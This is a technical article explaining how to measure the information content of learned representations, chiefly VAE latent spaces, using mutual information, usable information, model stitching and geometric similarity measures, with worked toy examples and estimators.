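# Comparing the information content of learned representations as a test of disentanglement

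## Representations, generative factors and information

Many neural networks compress each input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and work from that. The set of codes that a trained model assigns to its inputs is called a representation space. Two models that learn from the same images usually produce different spaces, sometimes with codes of different lengths, yet the two spaces can carry the same information about the images. Disentanglement concerns how a space arranges that information. In a disentangled space, separate numbers in the code stand for separate properties of the data, such as an object's colour or position. To test for disentanglement, researchers measure the information in each part of a space and compare it with either the known properties of the data or the parts of another model's space.

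### From a point to a posterior

The encoder is the network that compresses the picture into a code. Given a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, it might return ten numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) used this length for all of the more than 14,000 models they trained for *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Each position in the code is a latent dimension (some papers say "channel"). In an autoencoder, a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from the code, and training reduces the error of the rebuilt picture. The ten numbers must therefore contain all the information about the picture that the decoder needs to rebuild it.

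A plain autoencoder sends each picture to a single point. Nothing stops the points from gathering in isolated clusters, and as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, decoding a point from the empty region between clusters gives meaningless output. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, gives each picture a probability distribution over codes instead. This distribution is the picture's posterior. (Strictly it approximates the true posterior, which nobody can compute for a network of this kind.) In the usual version the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent dimension $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and the model draws the code by adding noise:

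$$z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

So a picture occupies a small cloud in the space, and the same picture yields a slightly different code on each draw. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the posterior, and the left-hand term is high when the decoder rebuilds the picture well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far the posterior is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Kingma and Welling's model gives this divergence a weight of $\beta = 1$. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) raises β above 1, which penalises the code more heavily for carrying information about the picture and usually makes the reconstruction worse.

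The noise makes the amount of information in such a code finite and measurable. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a noisy channel. Where the clouds of two pictures overlap, a code could have come from either picture. If a dimension's mean is 0 and its spread 1 for every picture, all the clouds coincide and the dimension carries no information. It can carry information only if the means move apart or the spreads shrink, and both changes raise the penalty.

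Uninformative dimensions are common enough that researchers exclude them by definition before starting their analysis. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts a dimension as informative only if its average divergence from the prior exceeds a threshold.

Much of the older work kept only the mean of each posterior distribution. Locatello and colleagues, for instance, computed their disentanglement scores this way. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, object that this ignores that data points may be only partially distinguishable. Two images can have different posterior means but posteriors that overlap almost completely, in which case the images cannot be reliably told apart from their sampled codes. Small VAEs remain convenient for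 this kind of measurement because their posteriors are available as formulas.

### Factors, bits and a toy dataset

A generative factor is a property that varies across the data and helped produce it. Researchers usually assume that a value is first drawn for each factor and an image is then generated from those values. Nobody has the full list of factors for photographs of the world, so the field has relied on images that people rendered or staged with known factors.

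The smallest useful example has eight equally likely pictures, one for each combination of two factors, shape and colour. The shape is a square or a disc, and the colour is light warm (yellow), light cool (sky blue), dark warm (maroon) or dark cool (navy).

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. For a variable $Z$ with probabilities $p(z)$ it is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

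and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Shape has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. Colour has four, so 2 bits. The whole picture has eight, so 3 bits, and here the factors' entropies add up to the total because shape and colour are independent.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) - H(Y,Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$$

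Suppose a latent dimension records only whether the picture is light or dark. Knowing its value narrows the four colours to two, which reduces the uncertainty about colour from 2 bits to 1, so the dimension holds 1 bit about colour. It holds 0 bits about shape. Another dimension is noisy and matches the shape nine times in ten. It leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about shape out of 1, so it holds 0.53 bits. In a real code, overlapping posteriors reduce information in the same way.

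Mutual information measures dependence of any form. Relabeling the values of a dimension or stretching its axis does not change it. This is useful when comparing two models that have no reason to use the same scale, but it also means that a high value does not imply that the information is easy to read out.

### The datasets that recur

Papers in this literature often use four image datasets. Each contains every combination of the listed values once, so its total entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of images.

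| Dataset | Factors (number of values) | Pictures | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy dataset | shape (2), colour (4) | 8 | 3 bits |
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 | 19.5 bits |
| Shapes3D | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 | 18.9 bits |
| cars3d | car type (183), azimuth (24), elevation (4) | 17,568 | 14.1 bits |
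| smallNORB | category (5), toy within category (10), lighting (6), elevation (9), azimuth (18) | 48,600 | 15.6 bits |

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains white shapes on a black background and was made as a "unit test" for disentanglement. Its documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white, so its entropy is 0 bits and no representation can hold information about it. Shapes3D, from *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), shows a coloured solid in a coloured room. smallNORB, from *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2005), contains images of fifty physical toys, recorded with two cameras. The table uses the count from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which is one picture per combination.

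Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, rendered 199 car models from 24 angles for a different purpose. Many papers still repeat those figures for the cars dataset, though they do not multiply out to its 17,568 images. According to galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cars3d*, the version used for disentanglement has 183 car types and four camera elevations. "Car type" is an odd factor because this single 7.5-bit label combines body shape, height, paint and whatever else distinguishes one car from another, much as "colour" in the toy dataset combines lightness and warmth.

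dSprites also shows why the KL penalty is no substitute for a measurement of information. Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model to rebuild its pictures while they slowly raised the permitted KL divergence. Below about 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) the model spent everything on position. Scale entered at around 6 nats, shape and rotation later, and the reconstructions were good by 23.8 nats. That is 34 bits, for a dataset with only 19.5 bits in it. The penalty is an upper bound on the information that the code transmits, and here the bound was loose.

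### What "disentangled" means

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the field's metrics, report that no definition of disentanglement is universally accepted. The most usable one splits the idea into three properties. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, named them modularity, compactness and explicitness, while Eastwood and Williams independently arrived at nearly the same three under other names. A representation is modular if each latent dimension is informative about at most one factor. It is compact if it captures each factor in a single dimension (Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or a few"). It is explicit if a simple predictor, typically linear, can recover the factors from it.

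A code can have some of the three properties of modularity, compactness and explicitness without the others, even when it represents only eight pictures. A code with one dimension each for shape, lightness and warmth is modular, since no dimension mixes shape with colour, and it is explicit, but it is not compact, because colour occupies two dimensions. A code with a single dimension of eight levels, one per picture, keeps all 3 bits and is perfectly compact, because each factor occupies only one dimension, but it is not modular, because that dimension mixes shape with colour.

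Compactness can also reduce explicitness. If the four colours are at positions 1 to 4 along one dimension, a linear rule cannot isolate the colour at position 2, because that takes two cuts and a linear rule makes only one. With lightness and warmth on separate dimensions, one straight cut isolates any of the four colours.

Ridgeway and Mozer would drop compactness from the definition, partly because a single dimension can represent some factors poorly. An angle from 0 to 360 degrees, for example, has a break in one dimension where 360 meets 0, whereas its sine and cosine, in two dimensions, keep neighbouring angles close together. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, keep compactness but rank it last. They point out that a model with more active dimensions than the data has factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because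 if each dimension encodes only one factor, some factor must take up at least two dimensions. Since experimenters rarely know the right number of dimensions in advance, ranking modularity above compactness seems right.

Compactness can still be a useful sign of disentanglement. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The standard VAE encoded position in four dimensions, and moving along some of them made the reconstructed dot jump abruptly. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and small steps along either moved the dot by small amounts.

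All three properties presuppose factors that vary independently, but in real data they often don't. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose type and colour are different concepts but are correlated. If the two cool discs are removed from the toy dataset, every remaining disc is warm. A dimension that records only shape then holds 0.25 bits about colour, because knowing that the shape is a disc rules out the cool colours. The code has not changed, but it is no longer modular by the strict definition.

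### The same information, turned

Changing the axes of a representation can change its modularity and compactness without changing its total information. Suppose we keep only the four warm pictures, so that colour is either light or dark and each factor carries 1 bit of information. Suppose also that a model puts shape on one axis ($s = -1$ for a square, $+1$ for a disc) and colour on the other ($c = -1$ for dark, $+1$ for light). The pictures then lie at the corners of a square. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees gives new coordinates $u = (s+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (c-s)/\sqrt{2}$.

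| Picture | $s$ | $c$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light disc | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| dark disc | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| light square | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| dark square | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The pair $(u, v)$ still identifies the picture, so the space still carries 2 bits, and a decoder can undo the turn and rebuild every picture as well as before. Half the time, $u$ is 1.41 or −1.41, which determines both shape and colour. The other half, $u$ is 0, and both shapes are equally likely. Knowing $u$ therefore leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about shape, so $u$ holds 0.5 bits about shape and, by the same calculation, 0.5 bits about colour. The same is true of $v$. Each dimension matched one factor exactly before the turn, but neither does afterwards.

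Other rotation angles break the match between coordinates and factors in different ways. At 30 degrees, each coordinate takes four distinct values, so without noise either coordinate alone would identify the picture and carry 1 bit about each factor. When the posteriors are wide, those for neighbouring values overlap and some of this information is lost.

A score that compares the information content of whole spaces must therefore rate the original and rotated spaces as identical. That rating is correct, but it doesn't show whether either space is disentangled. Any test of disentanglement has to examine individual dimensions.

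The Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, so it does not favour any particular rotation of a VAE's latent space. Burgess and colleagues argue that the preference comes from the posterior, whose noise is independent in each dimension. If one factor needs to be encoded more precisely than another, the model can give them different precision only by encoding them in different dimensions. By this argument, there is no such pressure to separate two factors that need equal precision. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled examples without built-in assumptions about models and data.

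### Two ways to test a dimension

When the factors are known, the obvious test is to tabulate the mutual information between every latent dimension and every factor. For the four warm pictures, each dimension of the original space shares 1 bit with its own factor and 0 bits with the other, while each dimension of the turned space shares 0.5 bits with each factor. Several metrics reduce such a table to a single score. These metrics need labels, so their scores depend on the choices made in labelling.

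Without labels, one can test for disentanglement by training the same model several times from different random starting points and checking whether the same dimensions reappear. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) introduced this approach, on the premise that there are more ways to entangle information than to disentangle it. If one run is rotated 20 degrees from the factors and another 70, their dimensions will not match. Runs that line up with the factors will match, apart from the order and direction of their axes.

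The two tests can disagree, as they did on cars3d. Murphy and colleagues took fifty trained β-VAEs with ten latent dimensions each and grouped the dimensions by the information they shared. Seven kinds of dimension recurred across the runs. The car-type factor was repeatedly split into the same fragments. This would count against the models on compactness, but it is hardly a fault, just as it would not be a fault if every run split the toy dataset's colour into lightness and warmth. Three of the seven kinds are harder to excuse because they combined information about the car with information about the camera angle. They were entangled according to the labels, even though the same mixture recurred across runs.

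## Deciding what "the same information" should mean

Two representation spaces can hold the same amount of information about a factor without sharing any of it. In the toy dataset, suppose the space $Z_1$ records only whether a picture is warm or cool, and $Z_2$ records only whether it is light or dark. Each space holds 1 bit about colour, but knowing whether a picture is warm does not help predict whether it is light. Comparing only the amounts of information would therefore wrongly suggest that the spaces match.

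Conditional mutual information exposes the difference. It is the number of bits that one variable adds for someone who already knows another:

$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = H(Y \mid Z_1) - H(Y \mid Z_1, Z_2)$$

If $Y$ is colour, someone who knows $Z_1$ still has 1 bit of uncertainty about it, and someone who knows both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ has none. So $I(Z_2; \text{colour} \mid Z_1)$ is 1 bit, whereas it would be 0 if the two spaces had the same content.

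### The same about one factor, the same about the whole input

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses this quantity to define two kinds of similarity, both of which mean exact equivalence. Two spaces are functionally similar for $Y$ when neither adds anything about $Y$ to the other, so that $I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2)$ and $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ are both 0. Two spaces are representationally similar when the same is true with the whole input $X$ in place of $Y$. Both quantities have to be 0 because one of them would still be 0 if one space contained everything in the other and more.

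Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every $Y$ that the input determines, as a picture determines its colour. The chain rule for information shows why:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) + I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1, Y)$$

The left side is what $Z_2$ adds about the picture. The right side splits this into what it adds about colour and what it adds about everything else. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is zero, both parts are zero. The same reasoning applies to a coarser version of a factor, so two spaces that carry the same information about colour must also carry the same information about warmth.

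The converse is false. If $Z_1$ records colour and $Z_2$ records colour and shape, neither adds anything about colour to the other, but $Z_2$ adds 1 bit about the picture. Two spaces can even agree on every factor taken singly and still differ in their information about the picture. A space that records only whether a picture belongs to the group "light disc or dark square" holds 0 bits about shape and 0 bits about colour, so on each factor it matches a space that records nothing, but it holds 1 bit about the picture.

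### Noiseless encoders keep everything

These definitions fail for an encoder that maps each input to a single point. The two codes below for the toy dataset each place the eight pictures at positions 1 to 8 along one latent dimension.

| Position | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow square | yellow square |
| 2 | yellow disc | sky blue square |
| 3 | sky blue disc | maroon square |
| 4 | sky blue square | navy square |
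| 5 | maroon square | yellow disc |
| 6 | maroon disc | sky blue disc |
| 7 | navy disc | maroon disc |
| 8 | navy square | navy disc |

In both codes the position identifies the picture, so each holds all 3 bits, neither adds anything to the other, and they count as identical under the definitions. The same is true of any one-to-one code of a finite dataset, even a list of random serial numbers, because $H(X \mid Z)$ is 0 and $I(X;Z)$ therefore equals the dataset's entropy. A network with real-valued outputs rarely sends two different images to exactly the same point, so almost any noiseless network, even an untrained one, gets the top score against almost any other.

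*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker case. If a message is encrypted with a public key, the ciphertext and the plain text determine each other, so they have the same Shannon information about any label, but only someone with unlimited computing power would find them equally useful.

### Posterior noise

One solution is to use encoders whose codes are noisy. Suppose noise blurs position 1 with position 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. Code A then keeps colour and loses shape, because its blurred neighbours differ only in shape. Code B keeps shape and lightness and loses warmth. Each code now holds 2 bits, and each would add 1 bit to the other. Because noise erases the distinctions between neighbours, the arrangement of a code affects which information it keeps.

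The posteriors of a VAE do this more gradually, which is why Murphy and colleagues define NMI and VI, their scores for comparing spaces, on posteriors. Using posteriors helps only to the extent that they overlap. Most of the cars3d models they examined kept all of the nearly 18,000 images apart, which made the content of the full spaces "trivially similar". None of the smallNORB models held more than about 80% of the dataset's information, and the similarity between runs of these models depended on the training method and its settings.

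### Usable information

The other way out is to limit the reader of the code. Xu and colleagues define the information that a stated class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. Let $L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ be the average loss of the best predictor in the class when it reads the code, and $L_{\mathcal{V}}(\varnothing)$ the loss of the best one that has no input. Usable information is how much the code reduces the loss:

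$$L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(y \mid z)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = L_{\mathcal{V}}(\varnothing) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$$

Here $f(y \mid z)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true value $y$ when its input is $z$.

Suppose the class consists of logistic rules, which turn a weighted sum of the code into a probability, and the task is to predict shape. In Code B all the squares come before all the discs, so a cut between positions 4 and 5 extracts the full bit. In Code A the squares are at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8. This arrangement is symmetric about the middle, so giving position any weight doesn't improve the prediction, and the best rule predicts 50% everywhere. Code A therefore has 0 bits of usable information about shape, although it has 1 bit of Shannon information. A predictor that could memorise the shape at each position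 would get the full bit from either code.

With no limit on the class of predictors, usable information equals Shannon information. With linear predictors and Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it equals the share of variance explained, $R^2$, multiplied by the variance of $Y$. Usable information is asymmetric, since predicting $Y$ from $Z$ may be easy where predicting $Z$ from $Y$ is hard. Processing the input can also increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes its label easier to predict. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

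Xu and colleagues also prove that the error of an estimate from samples shrinks as the sample grows, provided the class of predictors is not too rich. The drawback is that any answer depends on the class. Codes A and B hold the same information about shape for one class of predictors but not for another, so a result has to state its class.

### Stitching one network to another

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, applies the idea of a limited reader to whole networks. The experimenter joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver), freezes both, and trains a small connecting layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of the joined network minus the receiver's own loss. They keep the connecting layer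 simple, typically linear, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

Almudévar and Ortega show that the penalty estimates usable conditional information. If $h_2$ is the receiver's last part and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted connecting layers, then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \text{CE}\big(h_2(s(Z_1))\big) - \text{CE}\big(h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big)$$

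where CE is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the right answer.

Suppose the task is to name one of four colours, with a sender that records warm or cool and a receiver that records light or dark. Given "light", the receiver splits its probability evenly between yellow and sky blue, so its own loss is 1 bit. The receiver has no input that means "warm", so the best a connecting layer can do is supply a value halfway between light and dark. If the receiver interpolates smoothly, it then gives each colour a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. The penalty is 1 bit, which equals the conditional information.

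Accuracy would not reveal this. Suppose the receiver outputs "yellow" for light and "navy" for dark, which is right half the time. A connecting layer that maps warm to light and cool to dark is also right half the time, and so is the reverse stitch. Almudévar and Ortega's practical score is the ratio of stitched to native accuracy, which here would be a perfect 1 in both directions even though the two spaces have nothing in common.

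Even with the loss, a zero penalty is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests. The proof that perfect stitching implies zero conditional information assumes that if $H(Y \mid Z_1) \le H(Y \mid Z_2)$, then $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$. In the toy example, both entropies are 1 bit, yet $Z_2$ adds 1 bit. The formula has the same gap, because no predictor in its class may combine $Z_1$ with $Z_2$. Suppose there were two values that the receiver's own encoder never produces, and the receiver's output was "yellow or maroon" for one and "sky blue or navy" for the other. A connecting layer could use those values for warm and cool, and the estimate would drop to 0 even though $Z_2$ still adds 1 bit.

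Stitching also has to be tested in both directions. Any layer of a network is a perfect stitch from its input to its output, but if the layer discards information, no stitch can fully recover the input from the output. Almudévar and Ortega therefore take the lower of the two directional scores. They trained stitches for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, perhaps because neighbouring layers are so similar, but for many pairs it was large. They also scored the same encoders on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset and on its 20 broader categories. With rare exceptions, similarity was at least as high on the broader categories as on the classes, as the argument about coarser factors predicts.

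It is less clear what a successful stitch shows about content. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one digit classifier to use only background colour and another to use only the digit's shape. On images where colour and shape both determined the label, the colour model could be stitched into the shape model at every layer with no loss of accuracy. Under the conditional definition, this is the right result for the label, because either cue determines it and the other adds nothing, but it doesn't extend to the whole image. Stitching in the opposite direction also beat the baseline at some layers, so each model's representation counted as "better" than the other's.

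Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with random noise grouped into one cluster per class. When they stitched the clusters into an ImageNet classifier, accuracy reached 100% at the last three of six positions, compared with 76% for the classifier on its own task. This is not a normal use of the method, because the stitches learned a task that the receiver had not been trained on, but the result supports the explanation that a connecting layer mostly needs well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters stand for. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found that a late layer of one small network could be stitched into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy, and suspected that the stitch had found substitutes that happened to work.

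Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a fix. For each training image, they start from noise and adjust the pixels until the sender encodes the result almost the same way as the original. They then train the connecting layer on these substitutes, using the receiver's response to them as the target. The substitutes lack whatever the sender ignores, so a receiver that relies on that information responds to them differently than to the originals. Under ordinary stitching, a sender that had learned to use a coloured pixel that gave away the class looked similar to a normal classifier in the deep layers. With the substitutes, agreement quickly fell to chance.

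### Comparing the shape of two spaces

The commonest measures train nothing. They take one code per input and compare how the points are arranged. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be tables with a row for each input and a column for each latent dimension, with every column centred on zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|M_1^\top M_2\|_F^2}{\|M_1^\top M_1\|_F \; \|M_2^\top M_2\|_F}$$

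where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each space and correlates the two lists by rank. Procrustes analysis turns one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. Stochastic shape metrics, from Duong and colleagues in 2023, extend this kind of alignment from points to posteriors.

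The four warm pictures form a square, with shape on one axis and lightness on the other. Rotating the square leaves CKA, RSA and Procrustes at a perfect score. Stretching the lightness axis tenfold lowers their scores, even though a linear rule can undo the stretch exactly.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | Score after the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | inner products between inputs | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.71 |
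| RSA | rank order of distances | the same, and anything else that keeps the order | 0.87 |
| Procrustes, with scaling | positions after the best rotation | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.60 of variance explained |
| Stochastic shape metrics | posteriors after alignment | the transformations fixed in advance, such as rotations | depends on the posteriors |
| Linear regression | how well one space predicts the other | any invertible linear map | 1.00 |

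As Murphy and colleagues point out, stochastic shape metrics also require both spaces to have the same number of latent dimensions, which rules out many comparisons between models.

Whether a measure should ignore the stretch depends on the noise. Without noise, the stretch doesn't change what a flexible reader could extract, but with posteriors of fixed width, it makes light and dark easier to tell apart. A measure can also ignore too much. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) recounts that Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear CKA because earlier measures ignored every invertible linear map, and so made trained and untrained networks look alike. CKA can instead ignore too little. Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, though a stitch could discard them. *Contravariance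 Theory* (2026) proves that, in general, a CKA close to 1 guarantees good linear prediction, but the converse does not hold.

Because CKA, RSA and Procrustes all ignore rotation, none of them can test whether single dimensions match single factors.

### How these measures relate to usable information

For noiseless encoders, Almudévar and Ortega connect the geometric measures to conditional information as follows. The input fixes $Z_2$ completely, so what $Z_2$ adds about the input beyond $Z_1$ is just whatever part of $Z_2$ a predictor cannot rebuild from $Z_1$. With Gaussian errors of fixed size, that is the mean squared error. Let $E_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the smallest such error that the maps in the class $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. Dividing it by the variance gives a score with a maximum of 1:

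$$S(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{E_{\mathcal{V}}}{\text{Var}(Z_2)}$$

This is $R^2$, and they again take the lower score of the two directions. Allowing a wider class of maps can never lower the score. For every pair of layers in their data, rotations alone scored lowest, rotations with scaling came next, and unrestricted linear maps scored highest.

Procrustes is the version of this score that permits only rotations, so it is linked to usable information by definition, while the link for CKA and RSA is empirical. Across pairs of layers, the score with rotations and scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA, and 65% in SVCCA, a measure that keeps only the strongest directions in each space. The test covered only plain fully connected networks trained to classify images, and the paper calls the standard measures proxies for usable information. Even a close proxy can give a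 different value for a given pair, as with the stretched square (0.71 versus 0.60).

The same experiments support the one-way implication between the definitions. As the $R^2$ score approached 1, stitched networks became nearly certain to keep more than 95% of the native accuracy. Many pairs with a low $R^2$ also kept that much, because classifiers can predict the same label while discarding different details of the image.

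### How reliable the measures are

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from cases where the right answer is reasonably clear. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use representations that should differ by design. Three of these compare models trained on true or randomised labels, with or without a shortcut feature, or with different amounts of data augmentation, and the fourth compares layers at different depths of one network.

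No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the better half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at separating models by their use of shortcuts in an image network and a graph network, but only 0.38 on the language model BERT. Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of measure. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale each space scored 0.49 and 0.86 at distinguishing BERT models trained on true labels from those trained on randomised labels.

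The benchmark's lesson about single scores probably applies to VAE posteriors, but its rankings may not, because all 24 measures work on points and five of the six tests use only the last hidden layer of classifiers.

The choice of inputs can matter even more. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models by how well their representations matched the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Pretrained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545 on their scale. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Reporting the highest score among many pairs of layers also inflates similarity, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

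### A short guide to choosing

- For small VAEs and other encoders with posteriors, use Shannon information, because the noise already determines which inputs a reader can tell apart. First check that the spaces do not both hold the full entropy of the dataset.
- For noiseless encoders and one known factor, use usable conditional information with a stated class of predictors. If you stitch, run both directions, judge by loss as well as accuracy, and include an untrained sender as a control.
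- For noiseless encoders and the whole input, use linear $R^2$ in both directions if any linear rearrangement should count as the same. If distances matter, use Procrustes, or CKA when the spaces are too many to align one by one.
- For questions about disentanglement, use none of the rotation-blind measures. Score single dimensions instead, against factors or against the dimensions of other models.
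- In every case, settle the inputs and the preprocessing before looking at any score, and report both.

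## Estimating how much information a representation carries

Information scores for VAEs rest on one quantity, the mutual information $I(X;U)$ between an image $X$, picked at random from the dataset, and a code $U$, drawn from that image's posterior. $U$ can stand for a whole space, one latent dimension or several dimensions together. The training loss does not reveal this quantity, because the average KL penalty is a sum of two parts:

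$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(q(u|x)\,\|\,p(u)\big) = I(X;U) + D_{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

Here $p(u)$ is the prior and $q(u)$ is the aggregated posterior, the average posterior across all images. The second part accounts for at least 14 of the 34 bits that Burgess and colleagues' model used on dSprites. An estimator of the information has to isolate the first part.

### Monte Carlo with the aggregated posterior

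The most direct method is to sample codes and measure how much better each one fits its own image than it fits the dataset as a whole.

1. Pick an image at random and draw a code $u$ from its posterior.
2. Compute the density of $u$ under the posterior of every one of the $L$ images in the dataset, and average these densities.
3. Divide the density under the image's own posterior by this average, and take the base-2 logarithm.
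4. Repeat $N$ times and average the results.

$$I(X;U) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(u_n|x_n)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} q(u_n|x_k)}$$

Suppose a dataset has two images whose posteriors on a single dimension are Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. If a draw for the first image gives $u = 0.5$, its density is 0.352 under the first posterior and 0.130 under the second. These average to 0.241, so the draw contributes $\log_2(0.352/0.241) = 0.55$ bits to the information estimate. A draw of 1.3 would be closer to the second image's mean and contribute about −0.5 bits. Over many draws, the average approaches 0.49 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to tell the two images apart.

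Murphy and colleagues omit the factor $1/L$ from the denominator of the formula in their main text. Without it, the result is too low by $\log_2 L$, or 14.1 bits for cars3d. Since $I(X;U)$ cannot exceed $\log_2 L$, that result can never be positive, so the positive values they report must have come from the correct formula.

The same draws also give an estimate of the information about a generative factor $Y$. The numerator becomes the average density over all images that share the sampled image's value of $Y$. This takes almost no extra computation, because step 2 has already computed every density.

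Step 2 also makes the method computationally intensive. Murphy and colleagues used 200,000 draws for most datasets and 60,000 for dSprites, with standard errors of about 0.01 bits or less. One estimate therefore requires computing 3.5 billion posterior densities on cars3d and 44 billion on dSprites.

Averaging over a random subset of $M$ images in the denominator saves computation but biases the estimate. If the subset includes the image that produced the code, no draw can contribute more than $\log_2 M$ bits. If it excludes that image, the denominator can come close to zero, making the estimate too high. With the full dataset in the denominator, the remaining error is sampling noise. A large standard error, or a clearly negative value for a dimension that carries no information, indicates too few draws.

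### The Bhattacharyya fingerprint

A cheaper method skips the sampling of codes and asks only how much each pair of posteriors overlaps. The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions is

$$\text{BC}_{ij} = \int \sqrt{q(u|x_i)\,q(u|x_j)}\;du$$

It is 1 when the posteriors coincide and approaches 0 as they separate. For two Gaussians on one dimension, with means $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and spreads $\sigma_i, \sigma_j$, the integral has a closed form:

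$$\text{BC}_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_i\sigma_j}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}\right)$$

To fingerprint a dimension, draw a sample of $M$ images and fill an $M \times M$ matrix with their pairwise overlaps. The estimate is then

$$I(X;U) \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log_2\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{BC}_{ij}\right)$$

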